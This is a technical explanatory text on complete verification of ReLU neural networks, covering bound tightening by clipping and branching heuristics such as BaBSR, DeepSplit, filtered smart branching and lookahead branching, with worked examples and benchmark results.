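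The region shrinks because a split constraint also restricts the inputs. In the first hidden layer, z is linear in the inputs, so the constraint restricts them directly. For a deeper neuron, the verifier uses the stored linear bounds on z in terms of the inputs. If z ≥ 0, the upper bound must also be at least 0, which constrains the inputs. This constraint can tighten the bounds on neurons in every layer, including layers before the split.

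*Relaxed clipping* shrinks the input box. When neuron A is active, x1 + x2 ≥ 1, and since x2 is at most 1, x1 must be at least 0. The same argument applies to x2, so the range of each input shrinks from [−1, 1] to [0, 1]. The true region has a diagonal edge, so the smaller box still contains inputs that violate the constraint, such as (0, 0).

*Complete clipping* keeps the constraint itself and bounds each neuron with a multiplier, as β-CROWN does for the output. For the lower limit of B, the verifier minimises

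x1 + 2x2 − 0.5 + β(1 − x1 − x2)

over the original square, which gives β − 0.5 − |1 − β| − |2 − β|. As β varies, this traces straight pieces that meet at β = 1 and β = 2. It equals −3.5 at β = 0, −0.5 at β = 1 and 0.5 at β = 2, and falls after that, so the best bound is 0.5. The verifier can find the peak by sorting the points where the pieces meet, without any gradient steps. If there are several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time.

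| Bounds on neuron B when A is active | l | u | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | −3.5 | 2.5 | 1.46 |
| Relaxed clipping | −0.5 | 2.5 | 0.42 |
| Complete clipping | 0.5 | 2.5 | none (B is stable) |

Zhou and colleagues also tried Gurobi for this task. Even when limited to ten iterations, it took 2.47 seconds per round, while their own procedure took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU with similar accuracy. Complete clipping must still treat each neuron separately, so in large networks they apply it only to the neurons they expect to matter most.

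The output bound can supply a constraint as well. In the small network, bound propagation gave y ≥ 0.5 − x1 before any split. This already proves the property wherever x1 < 0.5, so only the inputs with x1 ≥ 0.5 remain. On that smaller box both pre-activations lie in [−0.5, 2], and the upper line of each neuron becomes 0.8z + 0.4. The new expression is

y ≥ 2.5 − 0.8(z1 + z2) − 0.8 = 1.7 − 1.6x1,

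which is at least 0.1. One clip has proved the property without splitting any neuron. Split constraints would have done nothing here: the smallest box around the inputs with x1 + x2 ≥ 0 is the whole square, and z2 keeps its full range.

Zhou and colleagues use such output constraints when their verifier splits the input region. They tested this on three competition benchmarks: stability proofs for neural controllers, the ACAS Xu networks, and networks used in computer systems.

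| | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers: subproblems | 142.3 million | 92.4 million | 5.3 million |
| Controllers: time | 115 s | 99 s | 84 s |
| ACAS Xu: subproblems | 7.2 million | 3.1 million | 1.5 million |
| ACAS Xu: time | 281 s | 151 s | 169 s |
| Computer systems: subproblems | 4.4 million | 2.7 million | 2.1 million |
| Computer systems: time | 1,581 s | 1,194 s | 2,846 s |

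Complete clipping removed 96% of the subproblems on the controllers but saved only about a quarter of the time, because each remaining subproblem took far longer. On the computer-systems networks, it needed a fifth fewer subproblems than relaxed clipping but took more than twice as long. The times without clipping seem to come from the 2024 competition report, so different hardware may explain some of the difference between them and the times with clipping.

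On harder problems, the extra work per subproblem reduced the total running time. For one proof about a quadrotor controller, the verifier without clipping ran out of time after three days. With relaxed clipping it finished in 58 hours. With complete clipping it finished in 22 hours, after processing 1.1 billion subproblems at about 14,000 a second.

The gains were smaller on benchmarks where the verifier splits neurons. Zhou and colleagues ran β-CROWN on these with and without clipping, using the same hardware. On one set of image classifiers, clipping raised the number of proved properties from 119 to 126, out of at most 168 that could be proved. On another, it raised the number from 135 to 140, out of at most 157. Adding cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that rule out combinations of phases, brought the totals to 131 and 144. On a vision transformer, clipping removed nearly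 45% of the subproblems and halved the average time.

### When tighter limits loosen a bound

Tighter intermediate bounds can make the output bound worse. Dropped split constraints are one cause. Another is that CROWN picks the slope of each lower line by a fixed rule, using 1 if u is larger than −l and 0 otherwise. This rule keeps the area between the upper and lower lines small, but it does not account for how the slope affects the output bound.

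For y = ReLU(x) with x in [−1.5, 1], u is smaller than −l, so the rule sets the slope to 0 and the lower bound is 0. If the range shrinks to [−0.9, 1], the rule sets the slope to 1 and the lower bound drops to −0.9, even though x is now known more precisely. An LP's bound can't loosen this way, because the triangle for the narrower range lies inside the triangle for the wider one.

Tuning the slopes would bring α-CROWN's bound back to 0 in this example. In a deep network, a few rounds of tuning per subproblem may not be enough to undo a bad starting slope. If the output bound from before the split is higher, the verifier can keep it, since it remains valid in both subproblems. Keeping the tighter of the old and new values of l and u is less effective, because a tighter limit in one layer can still switch a slope and loosen the bounds in later layers.

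*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds to two verifiers a technique that makes trial splits and uses the tighter l and u they produce to fix the phases of other neurons. Marabou, which runs on ordinary processors, also uses these tighter limits when it computes bounds, but α,β-CROWN does not, because there they could loosen the bounds.

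## Ranking neurons by their estimated effect on the output bound

A verifier that can bound subproblems quickly still has to choose which neuron to split. The choice should depend on the error from each neuron's relaxation multiplied by that error's effect on the output y. The relaxation overestimates the neuron's output by at most −ul/(u − l), and the weights between the neuron and y then scale this error up or down. Splitting the neuron with the widest range, or one whose range is centred on zero so that its phase is most uncertain, can be a poor choice because neither criterion accounts for these weights.

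Suppose the small network gains a third neuron, C, with pre-activation 10x2 and a tiny output weight:

y = 2.5 − ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2) − 0.01 · ReLU(10x2).

C has the widest range, [−10, 10], and its largest gap is 5, compared with 1 for each of z1 and z2. But C can lower the bound by at most 5 × 0.01 = 0.05, while z1 and z2 can each lower it by up to 1. If the verifier splits z1, and then z2 in the active subproblem, it gets three leaves with bounds of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, which completes the proof without splitting C. If it splits C first, the two subproblems have bounds of −0.5 and −0.6. With frozen intermediate bounds, each of them then needs the same two splits, so the verifier produces six leaves.

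In a real network the verifier has to compare hundreds or thousands of neurons in every subproblem, so it needs a score that takes very little time to compute.

### Neurify: the gradient of the output

*Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) introduced Neurify, a verifier that ranks unstable neurons by the gradient of the output with respect to their pre-activations. The idea came from ReluVal, an earlier verifier by the same group that used gradients to choose which input range to split.

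The gradient measures a neuron's effect on the output but leaves out the size of its relaxation error. A neuron with range [−0.01, 2] and output weight −3 is active almost everywhere, and its relaxation can lower the bound by only about 0.03. A ranking by gradient size puts it first because its gradient is three times that of z1. The size of the gradient also doesn't show whether the relaxation error lowers or raises y. In the flipped version of the small network, both neurons have gradients of the same size as in the original, but splitting them cannot improve the LP bound.

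The published results give little evidence of how well this ranking works. On a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, splitting cut Neurify's timeouts from 58 to 12 out of 100 images when each pixel could change by 5 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, but that test didn't compare different rankings. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2020) reports that the Neurify code splits every neuron in one layer before moving to the next. On the 4,804-ReLU network, it skipped the convolutional layers and started with the fully connected ones. If that report is correct, the gradient played at most a minor part in Neurify's results.

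### BaBSR: an estimate of the gain

Bunel and colleagues designed BaBSR to estimate how much each split would raise the lower bound. Computing this properly would take up to two backward passes through the network for every unstable neuron. BaBSR scores all of them in a single pass, using

s = | min( (u/(u − l)) · vb, (u/(u − l) − 1) · vb ) − (ul/(u − l)) · max(v, 0) |,

and splits the neuron with the largest s. Here b is the neuron's bias, the constant in its pre-activation, and v is the rate at which y falls as the neuron's output rises. In the last hidden layer, v is minus the neuron's output weight. For earlier layers, the verifier works back from the output, multiplying by the weights and by the slope of each neuron it passes: 1 for an active neuron, 0 for an inactive one and u/(u − l) for an unstable one.

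The formula comes from a form of bound propagation in which both lines around an unstable ReLU have the slope u/(u − l). Before a split, the neuron contributes two constants to the lower bound on y:

- −(u/(u − l)) · vb, from the neuron's bias;
- (ul/(u − l)) · max(v, 0), from the height of the upper line at z = 0. This is never positive. Its size is the largest gap of the triangle multiplied by the neuron's effect on y, and it is 0 if a larger output would raise y.

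The split removes the second constant in both subproblems, so the formula subtracts it. The first constant becomes 0 in the inactive subproblem, where the neuron outputs 0, and −vb in the active one. The two expressions inside the minimum are the resulting changes, with the inactive case first. BaBSR uses the smaller change because the worse subproblem determines the overall bound.

For z1 in the original small network, l = −2, u = 2, b = 0 and v = 1. The minimum is 0 and the last term is −(−4/4) · 1, so s = 1. The score of z2 is also 1. Yet splitting either neuron leaves the overall bound at −0.5. To see why, we can divide each bound into its constant and the lowest value of the terms that contain x1 and x2.

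| | Constant | Lowest value of the input terms | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| z1 ≤ 0 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| z1 ≥ 0 | 1.5 | −2 | −0.5 |

The constant rises by 1 in both subproblems, as BaBSR estimates. But in the active subproblem the slope for z1 also rises, from 0.5 to 1, and the input terms fall by as much as the constant rises. BaBSR leaves out the second change because following it back to the inputs would take the extra passes that the method is meant to avoid. Bunel and colleagues justify this shortcut by saying they observed on their data sets that the two constants usually account for most of the improvement when the weights and biases in each layer are of similar size.

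In this network the mistake does no harm, because both neurons need splitting. However, the scores sum to 2, while the two splits together raise the bound by only 1.

The formula also picks the right neuron in the example from Swisa and Katz, where the output is y = −ReLU(2x1) + ReLU(x1 − x2) and splitting the first neuron immediately settles one of the two cases. The first neuron scores 1, and the second scores 0 because increasing its output would raise y.

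A bias makes the estimate less reliable. Neuron A, with pre-activation x1 + x2 − 1, has the range [−3, 1] and a largest gap of 0.75. If its output weight is −1, then v = 1, and the bias constant changes by −0.25 in the inactive case and 0.75 in the active case. Adding the gap to the smaller change gives a score of 0.5. If the output weight is +1, then v = −1 and the gap term is zero. The smaller change is now −0.75, an estimated loss, but the absolute value turns it into a score of 0.75. So A scores higher with an output weight of +1, even though its triangle does not loosen the LP bound in that case.

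Bunel and colleagues found that splits in the sparsest convolutional layer, the one whose weight matrix has the most zeros, often do little to tighten the bound, so BaBSR splits neurons there only when the scores in other layers are small. When all scores are close to zero, they consider the scores uninformative and suggest another method, such as a random choice that favours the other layers. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) describes a backup score for such cases, −(ul/(u − l)) · max(v, 0). This is the largest relaxation error multiplied by its effect, and it gives A a score of 0 when the output weight is +1.

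### BaBSR on convolutional networks

Bunel and colleagues tested BaBSR on two convolutional networks that classify handwritten digits. The properties concerned robustness to pixel changes of up to ε, with several values of ε to get both easy and hard cases. Each solver had one hour per property on a single processor core.

They first screened the solvers on easy properties, those that a MIP solver could settle in 100 seconds. Reluplex, Planet and Neurify timed out on every one with the same limit. So did reluBaB, a branch-and-bound method that always splits the first unstable neuron it finds and recomputes all intermediate bounds by LP. A method that splits the input region solved some of the properties but did much worse than the MIP solver. Only BaBSR and ERAN, a verifier that also uses mixed-integer programming in its complete mode, did well enough for the full test.

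| | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU neurons | 1,226 | 4,804 |
| Properties | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Range of ε (full brightness = 1) | 0.11 to 0.14 | 0.14 to 0.175 |
| Time per LP | 0.17 s | more than 2 s |
| Easier properties | BaBSR well ahead of MIP | BaBSR well ahead of MIP |
| Hardest properties | MIP slightly ahead | BaBSR well ahead of MIP |

BaBSR had the best overall result on both networks. On the larger one, its lead over the MIP solver was especially wide for false properties, where the task is to find a counterexample. ERAN came last on the smaller network but beat the MIP solver on the larger one.

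Bunel and colleagues conjecture that BaBSR loses on the hardest properties of the smaller network because, after many splits, its rough scores no longer reflect the improvements that the remaining splits would bring. They consider the results on the larger network consistent with this. Each LP takes so much longer there that BaBSR can make at most a tenth as many splits in an hour, so it may never reach the point where the scores become unreliable. In a further test on 27 small networks, BaBSR was again ahead on easy properties and the MIP solver was ahead on difficult ones.

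The conjecture is plausible, but the experiments don't separate it from other explanations. The larger network changes the MIP solver's workload as well as the number of splits, and Bunel and colleagues did not measure how the accuracy of the scores changes during the search. Loose intermediate bounds may also have slowed the MIP solver. To make the comparison fair, Bunel and colleagues gave it the same l and u as BaBSR, which came from fast but loose methods, and Tjeng and colleagues had found that a MIP solver runs far faster with tight values. Bunel and colleagues suggest that tighter intermediate bounds could explain why ERAN overtook the MIP solver on the larger network.

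The experiments don't show how much of BaBSR's success comes from the ranking. The paper introducing BaBSR attributes its lead over Planet and Reluplex to the ranking and to its ability to stop early when it finds a counterexample, but those two programs also used a different, potentially slower LP solver. The comparison with reluBaB doesn't isolate the ranking either, because reluBaB both chooses neurons naively and spends far more time on intermediate bounds. A test of the ranking alone would keep the bounding method and replace only the score.

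### When neurons move together

BaBSR scores each neuron as if splitting it changed nothing else in its layer. This fails when several neurons have nearly the same pre-activation. Suppose ten neurons have the same pre-activation x1, with x1 in [−1, 1], and output weights of −0.1. Each has a largest gap of 0.5 and a score of 0.05. Another neuron, with pre-activation x2 in the same range and an output weight of −0.5, scores 0.25, so BaBSR splits it first. But fixing the phase of one of the ten fixes the phase of all ten. If the verifier recomputes l and u under the split constraint, that split removes errors with a combined effect of up to 0.5.

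Bunel and colleagues built a set of 81 small networks, called TwinStream, to study such correlations. Each network contains two identical copies of a smaller network, which receive the same inputs. The last layer subtracts one copy's output from the other's and adds a positive constant. The output y always equals that constant, so y > 0 is true, but a verifier that relaxes the copies separately does not account for the cancellation.

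The MIP solver did best on this set, and the two methods that split input ranges did worst. Among the methods that split neurons, BaBSR and reluBaB had the poorest results. Bunel and colleagues attribute reluBaB's result to the time it spends on LPs, and BaBSR's to its score, which estimates the effect of a split while holding everything else constant. They say this estimate is too loose to be useful when one split shifts the bounds of many other neurons.

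A variant called BaBSRL did better than both. It uses BaBSR's score but tightens the intermediate bounds of one layer by LP after each split, which is much faster than tightening every layer. The test doesn't show whether the improvement comes from the tighter relaxation itself or from the better choices it makes possible. Bunel and colleagues expect BaBSRL to suit large networks with strong correlations, where the MIP solver is likely to become too slow, but they did not test this. They also caution that the TwinStream networks may not resemble trained networks because their weights are random.

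### VeriNet: tracking each neuron's error

Henriksen and Lomuscio took their score directly from the bounding method of their verifier, VeriNet. For each neuron, VeriNet stores one linear expression in the inputs, computed as if every earlier unstable neuron were on its lower line. It also stores an error for each of those earlier neurons, which is the change in the expression if that neuron were on its upper line instead. Both lines have slope u/(u − l), so the gap between them is constant. It equals −ul/(u − l), the same as the largest gap of the triangle.

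Each later layer multiplies these errors by its weights and slopes, so each error at the output is the product of a neuron's relaxation error and its effect on the output. If the output is the single number y, a neuron's score is the absolute value of its error at the output when that error is negative, and 0 otherwise. In the small network, the errors of z1 and z2 are both −1 at the output, so both neurons score 1, as with BaBSR.

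VeriNet works with the class scores directly, so its rule adds two terms. The first is the amount by which the neuron's error can lower the correct class's score, multiplied by the number of rival classes not yet ruled out, since raising the lower bound on the correct class's score helps against all of them. The second is the total amount by which the error can raise the scores of those rivals. The rule does not subtract one effect from the other, so a neuron whose error lowers the scores of the correct class and a rival equally can still rank high, although the error does not change the difference between them.

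On fully connected digit classifiers, VeriNet was about ten times as fast as Neurify for most true properties that required splitting. On the convolutional network with 4,804 ReLUs, VeriNet proved 42 of 50 images robust to pixel changes of up to 5 steps, and Neurify proved 37. These results favour choosing neurons across the whole network over choosing them layer by layer. They don't show whether VeriNet's score is better than Neurify's gradient, because the Neurify code did not choose across layers.

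### DeepSplit: counting the effect on later neurons

A neuron's error also widens the ranges of neurons in later layers, which makes their triangles larger. VeriNet's score leaves this out. Henriksen and Lomuscio, in *DEEPSPLIT* (2021), distinguish three effects of a split:

- The *direct effect* is the removal of the neuron's own error from the output.
- The *indirect effect* is the tightening of the relaxations of later neurons.
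- The *propagation effect* is the change of slope, from u/(u − l) to 0 or 1. This is the change that cancelled the gain in the active subproblem of the small network.

DeepSplit includes the first two. It omits the propagation effect because, in Henriksen and Lomuscio's experiments, it did not seem to matter much for ReLU networks. The score of a neuron h is

s(h) = direct(h) + Σ α(h, k) · s(k),

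where the sum runs over the neurons k in later hidden layers. The direct part is VeriNet's score, extended to any property made up of linear conditions on the outputs. The factor α(h, k) is an estimate of the fraction of k's relaxation error that splitting h would remove. If e is the error of h when it reaches the pre-activation of k, then

α(h, k) = e/u for e ≥ 0, and e/l for e < 0,

with l and u the intermediate bounds of k. The reasoning is that k becomes stable, and its error disappears, once u falls to 0 or l rises to 0. If splitting h lowers u by e, it covers the fraction e/u of that distance. The last hidden layer has no indirect effect, so the verifier scores it first and then works backwards.

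A second hidden layer shows how this can change the choice. Let neuron D receive the outputs of z1 and z2, and let

zD = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) − 2

y = 0.5 − ReLU(zD).

The two ReLUs never sum to more than 2, so D is always inactive and y is always 0.5. However, the verifier only bounds each ReLU between z/2 and z/2 + 1. This gives D the range [−3, 1] and a relaxation error of 0.75, and the resulting lower bound on y is −0.5.

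The errors of z1 and z2 are each 1 when they reach D, and D's slope of 1/4 reduces each to 0.25 at the output. Removing either error should lower D's upper limit from 1 to 0, so α = 1, and each neuron's score also includes D's entire score.

| Neuron | Direct | Indirect | DeepSplit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| z2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| D | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

With the direct score alone, the verifier splits D first. This finishes the inactive subproblem immediately, but the active one still has a bound of −0.5, so the verifier must also split z1 and z2, producing four leaves. DeepSplit splits z1 first. In the inactive subproblem, D's upper limit falls to 0, as estimated, and D becomes stable. In the active subproblem, the limit stays at 1 because of the propagation effect, so the verifier must also split z2. This produces three leaves without splitting D. With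 the same l and u, BaBSR's formula gives all three neurons a score of 0.25, so it does not favour either order.

The indirect score does not fully capture the correlations in TwinStream because it passes a neuron's error only to later layers and ignores other neurons in the same layer whose phases the split would fix.

Henriksen and Lomuscio compared DeepSplit with other verifiers that run on ordinary processors, using seven image classifiers from the 2020 verification competition and a limit of 30 minutes per property. On the fully connected networks, DeepSplit was 90 times as fast as VeriNet and 157 times as fast as nnenum, another competition tool. On the convolutional networks, it was 12.3 times as fast as VeriNet and 7.4 times as fast as nnenum. These figures compare each tool's total time on its own fastest cases, so the tools may have solved different properties. DeepSplit's advantage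 in the number of solved properties was smaller. On the fully connected networks, it proved 109 true properties, against 107 for nnenum. On the convolutional networks, it proved 240, against 251 for ERAN in its complete mode, but found 42 counterexamples to ERAN's 3.

DeepSplit also improved the bounds and the way it passes split constraints to the LP solver, so the overall speedup does not isolate the effect of the score. To measure that effect, Henriksen and Lomuscio tested DeepSplit on a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, switching off one improvement at a time.

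| Version | Properties solved | Time | Average number of subproblems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 75 | 31.6 s | 8,643 |
| Direct score only | 75 | 429.9 s | 174,040 |
| Looser split constraints in the LP | 75 | 184.7 s | 82,966 |
| Looser bound propagation | 72 | 5,568.3 s | 1,470,569 |

The indirect score reduced the number of subproblems by a factor of 20 and the time by a factor of almost 14. This is much cleaner evidence for a ranking than the BaBSR experiments provide, because the bounding method stayed the same. However, it covers only one network, which has a single later hidden layer for the indirect effect to act on. Tighter bound propagation reduced the number of subproblems even more, by a factor of 170.

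### Gain per second

The scores so far estimate the gain from a split but not the time needed to bound the two subproblems. That time can vary a lot if the verifier recomputes intermediate bounds, because a split in an earlier layer requires recomputing the bounds of more layers. *Cost Adjusted Branching*, a rule from *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022), divides the estimated gain by the expected computing time and picks the split with the highest ratio. The same paper proposes a different score for verifiers that bound several neurons jointly. It uses the Lagrange multipliers of the joint constraints to measure how strongly each constraint affects the current bound, then scores each neuron by adding up these sensitivities over the constraints that involve it.

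BaBSR's score is still used as a first filter. According to Davis and colleagues, FSB, currently the most advanced branching heuristic in α,β-CROWN, uses the score to select a few candidates, then tries them out before choosing one.

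## Trying splits before choosing one

BaBSR's score estimates a split's gain without making the split. A verifier can also make the split, bound both subproblems, record the result and undo the split. Doing this for every unstable neuron and keeping the best split is called *strong branching*, a term from integer programming. The trial includes effects that the quick scores leave out. For z1 in the small network, BaBSR estimates a gain of 1, while the trial gives actual bounds of 0.5 for the inactive subproblem and −0.5 for the active one.

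Since each trial gives two bounds, the verifier needs a rule for combining them. It can rank neurons by the smaller of the two, because that is the bound that holds for the original problem. Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, use an average instead. If L is the bound before the split, which is negative, and L1 and L2 are the bounds after it, their measure is

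m = (min(L1, 0) + min(L2, 0) − 2L) / (−2L).

The score m is 0 if neither bound rises and 1 if both reach zero. A bound above zero counts as zero, because the verifier discards the subproblem however far above zero its bound is. For z1 in the small network, L = −0.5 and m = (0 − 0.5 + 1)/1 = 0.5. A score based only on the smaller bound would be 0 for this split, because that bound stays at −0.5. The average is more informative here because the split finishes one of the two subproblems.

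### The price of trying every neuron

Strong branching computes two bounds for every unstable neuron before each split. On the larger digit network that Bunel and colleagues used to test BaBSR, which has 4,804 ReLUs, solving one LP took more than 2 seconds. If every neuron were unstable, choosing one split would take 9,608 LPs, or more than five hours. If only a tenth were unstable, it would still take about half an hour, and the time limit for the whole proof was one hour.

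Computing bounds faster doesn't make strong branching any faster relative to a verifier that uses a quick score. In a network with 3,172 unstable neurons, such a verifier could make about 3,000 splits in the time strong branching needs to choose one. Strong branching would have to shrink the search by a similar factor to save time overall. Even when producing training data for a learned branching heuristic, which can be done in advance, Lu and Kumar tried splitting only the neurons that BaBSR rated highly, plus a random sample covering at least 5% of each layer.

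Still, taking extra time to choose a split can be worthwhile, especially early in the search. A useless first split doubles all the work that follows because it leaves the verifier with two copies of the original problem, whereas a useless split deep in the search duplicates only a small part of the work. Lu and Kumar observed that a few poor choices at the beginning or in the middle can greatly increase the total number of splits. They also found that a heuristic that chooses poorly for one problem is likely to do so again for its two subproblems, because they usually resemble it.

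### Filtered smart branching

*Filtered smart branching* (FSB), which De Palma and colleagues introduced in 2021, tries only a few neurons:

1. Score every unstable neuron with a version of BaBSR's score.
2. From each layer, shortlist the neuron with the highest score and the neuron with the highest backup score (relaxation error times effect on y).
3. For each neuron on the shortlist, compute a lower bound for both of its subproblems by fast bound propagation.
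4. Split the neuron whose smaller bound is the largest.

Step 4 picks the neuron that maximises min(L1, L2). The network with 3,172 ReLUs has three hidden layers, so the shortlist contains at most six neurons and a decision takes at most 12 trial bounds, whereas strong branching could need 6,344. The trial bounds are looser than the ones the verifier later uses to decide whether to discard a subproblem, but they are only used to rank the shortlisted neurons.

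De Palma and colleagues also changed the part of BaBSR's score that depends on the neuron's bias, to favour splits that improve both subproblems over splits that improve only one.

FSB was tested on three convolutional networks that classify small colour photographs, with 100 properties per network and a limit of one hour per property. All versions used the same bounding method, so the comparison isolated the effect of ranking, which the original BaBSR experiments did not do. Wang and colleagues later repeated the comparison on the same networks with β-CROWN as the bounding method.

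| Bounding method and network | Time with BaBSR's score | Time with FSB | Subproblems with BaBSR's score | Subproblems with FSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Palma and colleagues, smallest (3,172 ReLUs) | 823 s | 546 s | 146,700 | 85,434 |
| De Palma and colleagues, wide (6,244 ReLUs) | 524 s | 247 s | 67,496 | 20,324 |
| De Palma and colleagues, deep (6,756 ReLUs) | 234 s | 32 s | 15,443 | 1,702 |
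| β-CROWN, smallest | 226 s | 118 s | 509,609 | 208,018 |
| β-CROWN, wide | 118 s | 78 s | 217,691 | 116,913 |
| β-CROWN, deep | 6.1 s | 5.7 s | 205 | 41 |

FSB reduced the time and the number of subproblems in all six comparisons. In the first test, it also cut the share of timeouts from 20% to 12% on the smallest network, from 11% to 6% on the wide one, and from 4% to zero on the deep one. The averages probably understate the gain, because they count each timeout as one hour when the proof might have taken much longer.

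De Palma and colleagues also tested the modified score without trials to separate the two effects. On the wide network, the score alone cut the average time from 524 to 300 seconds, and adding trials saved only another 53 seconds. On the deep network, the score alone made the verifier slightly slower, at 256 seconds, because it tended to select neurons in earlier layers, where each split requires recomputing more intermediate bounds. Adding trials cut the time to 32 seconds.

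The trials took a negligible share of the time in that experiment, because the bounding method ran 100 rounds of optimisation on every subproblem and a trial bound needs only one or two quick passes. How much time FSB saves also depends on the bounding method. With β-CROWN on the deep network, FSB needed a fifth as many subproblems but cut the time by only 7%. A GPU can bound 205 subproblems in very few batches, so there was probably little time left to save.

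α,β-CROWN now uses a variant called k-FSB. Akinwande and colleagues describe it as taking the k neurons with the highest BaBSR scores and choosing among them by trial, with a small k as the default. With k = 1 there is nothing to compare and the result is simply BaBSR's choice. If k covered every unstable neuron, the method would be strong branching with a fast bound.

### What one trial split can miss

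Both strong branching and FSB stop after one split, so they can undervalue a split that pays off only after the next one. Suppose the small network gains a third input, x3 in [−1, 1], and two neurons, E and F, that both have x3 as their pre-activation:

y = 2.5 − ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2) − 0.2 · ReLU(x3) + 0.2 · ReLU(x3).

Neuron E has output weight −0.2 and neuron F has output weight 0.2. Their contributions to y always cancel, so the true minimum of y is still 0.5. But the relaxation treats them separately, and at x3 = 0 it allows E to output 0.5 while F outputs 0. This lowers the bound from −0.5 to −0.6.

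Splitting E removes that error in both subproblems, so both bounds are −0.5. Splitting z1 gives a bound of 0.4 in the inactive subproblem and leaves the active one at −0.6. If all three neurons are on the shortlist, the max-min rule picks E. But each subproblem from splitting E is as hard as the original small network and needs three leaves, so the verifier needs six in total. If the verifier starts with z1, it finishes with three leaves and never has to split E.

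A second level of trial splits reveals the difference.

| First split | Bounds after one level | Smaller bound | Bounds after splitting again | Smallest bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z1, then z2 where needed | 0.4 and −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 |
| z2, then z1 where needed | 0.4 and −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 |
| E, then z1 in both subproblems | −0.5 and −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5 | −0.5 |

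After one level of splitting, E is ahead by 0.1. After two levels, z1 and z2 have each led to a complete proof, while E is still at −0.5.

Other methods can get this right without looking further ahead. Lu and Kumar's average gives z1 a score of 0.5 and E a score of 0.17 after a single level, because it gives credit for the finished subproblem. BaBSR's untested scores, 1 for z1 and z2 and 0.1 for E, also give the right order. The original FSB would not try E, because it shortlists only the top neurons of each layer, and this network has only one hidden layer.

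### Lookahead branching

Davis and colleagues built a general method, *lookahead branching*, around the idea of simulating several splits in a row. Its main version uses two levels:

1. Shortlist some unstable neurons with a quick measure.
2. For each one, simulate the split and propagate bounds in both subproblems.
3. In each of these, choose a second neuron with an ordinary branching heuristic, simulate that split too, and propagate bounds again.
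4. Combine the results into one score for the first neuron, and undo all the simulated splits.
5. Make the split with the highest score.

FSB is the special case with one level, applied at every decision. A second level raises the number of trial bounds per candidate from two to six, so Davis and colleagues use it only near the top of the search, where a bad split wastes the most work. In Marabou, they use it for the top five levels of the search and then return to the ordinary heuristic. Those levels contain at most 31 subproblems, so with ten candidates in each, the simulations take at most 1,860 rounds of bound propagation in the whole search.

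For Marabou they score a split by the number of unstable neurons whose phases it settles. If it settles a neurons in one subproblem and b in the other, the score is

ab / (a + b + 1).

This *balance score* is higher for splits that settle neurons in both subproblems. Settling 5 neurons in each gives 25/11, or about 2.3, while settling 9 in one and 1 in the other gives only 9/11, or about 0.8, although the total is the same. When simulating two levels of splits, the verifier counts the settled neurons at the end of each path and applies the formula at each split on the way back up.

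The balance score never exceeds the smaller of the two counts, so a split that settles 100 neurons in one subproblem and none in the other scores 0, the same as a split that settles nothing. The score also doesn't account for how much the settled neurons affect the output. In the example above, splitting E settles F in both subproblems and scores 1/3, while splitting z1 settles no other neuron and scores 0. A deeper simulation helps only if the score measures something that matters for the proof. Here, counting after a second split still ranks E above z1, because splitting z1 and then z2 settles no other neurons.

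Marabou's shortlist has a similar limitation. It contains the ten neurons whose phases are most uncertain, judged only by how their ranges lie around zero. It can therefore include neurons with almost no effect on y and leave out ones with a large effect.

For α,β-CROWN, Davis and colleagues shortlist 15 neurons by their BaBSR scores and use a score based on the tightening of bounds:

S = S0 + λ · S⁺S⁻ / (S⁺ + S⁻ + 1).

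Here S0 is the score of the first split, S⁺ and S⁻ are the scores found in its two subproblems, and λ is a discount, set to 0.5. The fraction is again smaller than either S⁺ or S⁻, so the second level adds less than half of the smaller of the two. This can change the order of neurons whose scores were close after one level, but a neuron that was clearly behind can move ahead only if the scores in both its subproblems are large.

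### Results in Marabou

Davis and colleagues added lookahead to two of Marabou's heuristics, BaBSR and *pseudo-impact*. Pseudo-impact estimates how much splitting a neuron would change the total violation of constraints in Marabou's current attempt at a counterexample. The table lists the number of problems solved, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem.

| Benchmark | Problems | BaBSR | BaBSR with lookahead | Pseudo-impact | Pseudo-impact with lookahead |
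|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regions defined by activation patterns | 235 | 30 | 47 | 19 | 24 |
| Networks used in computer systems | 120 | 80 | 80 | 82 | 94 |
| Digits, 20 layers of 20 neurons | 500 | 183 | 192 | 130 | 141 |
| Digits, 2 layers of 256 | 500 | 370 | 369 | 405 | 407 |
| Digits, 4 layers of 256 | 500 | 281 | 286 | 298 | 295 |
| Digits, 6 layers of 256 | 500 | 248 | 254 | 240 | 240 |

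The paper's headline figure of up to 57% more solved problems comes from the largest gain, from 30 solved problems to 47. Four fifths of that benchmark still went unsolved. Across the 2,000 digit problems, lookahead added 19 solved problems to BaBSR's 1,082 and 10 to pseudo-impact's 1,073, but it solved slightly fewer in two of the eight digit comparisons. On the computer-systems networks, pseudo-impact solved considerably more problems with lookahead, while BaBSR solved the same number.

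Whether lookahead saves time depends on how hard the problem is. On a hard problem from the computer-systems benchmark, it cut the total time from 538 to 66 seconds, including 7 seconds for lookahead itself. On an easy one, it raised the time from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds, almost all of it spent on simulated splits, which the search hardly needed. A verifier could avoid much of this slowdown by starting lookahead only after the ordinary search has run for a few seconds, but by then it would already have chosen the splits at the top of the search tree without lookahead.

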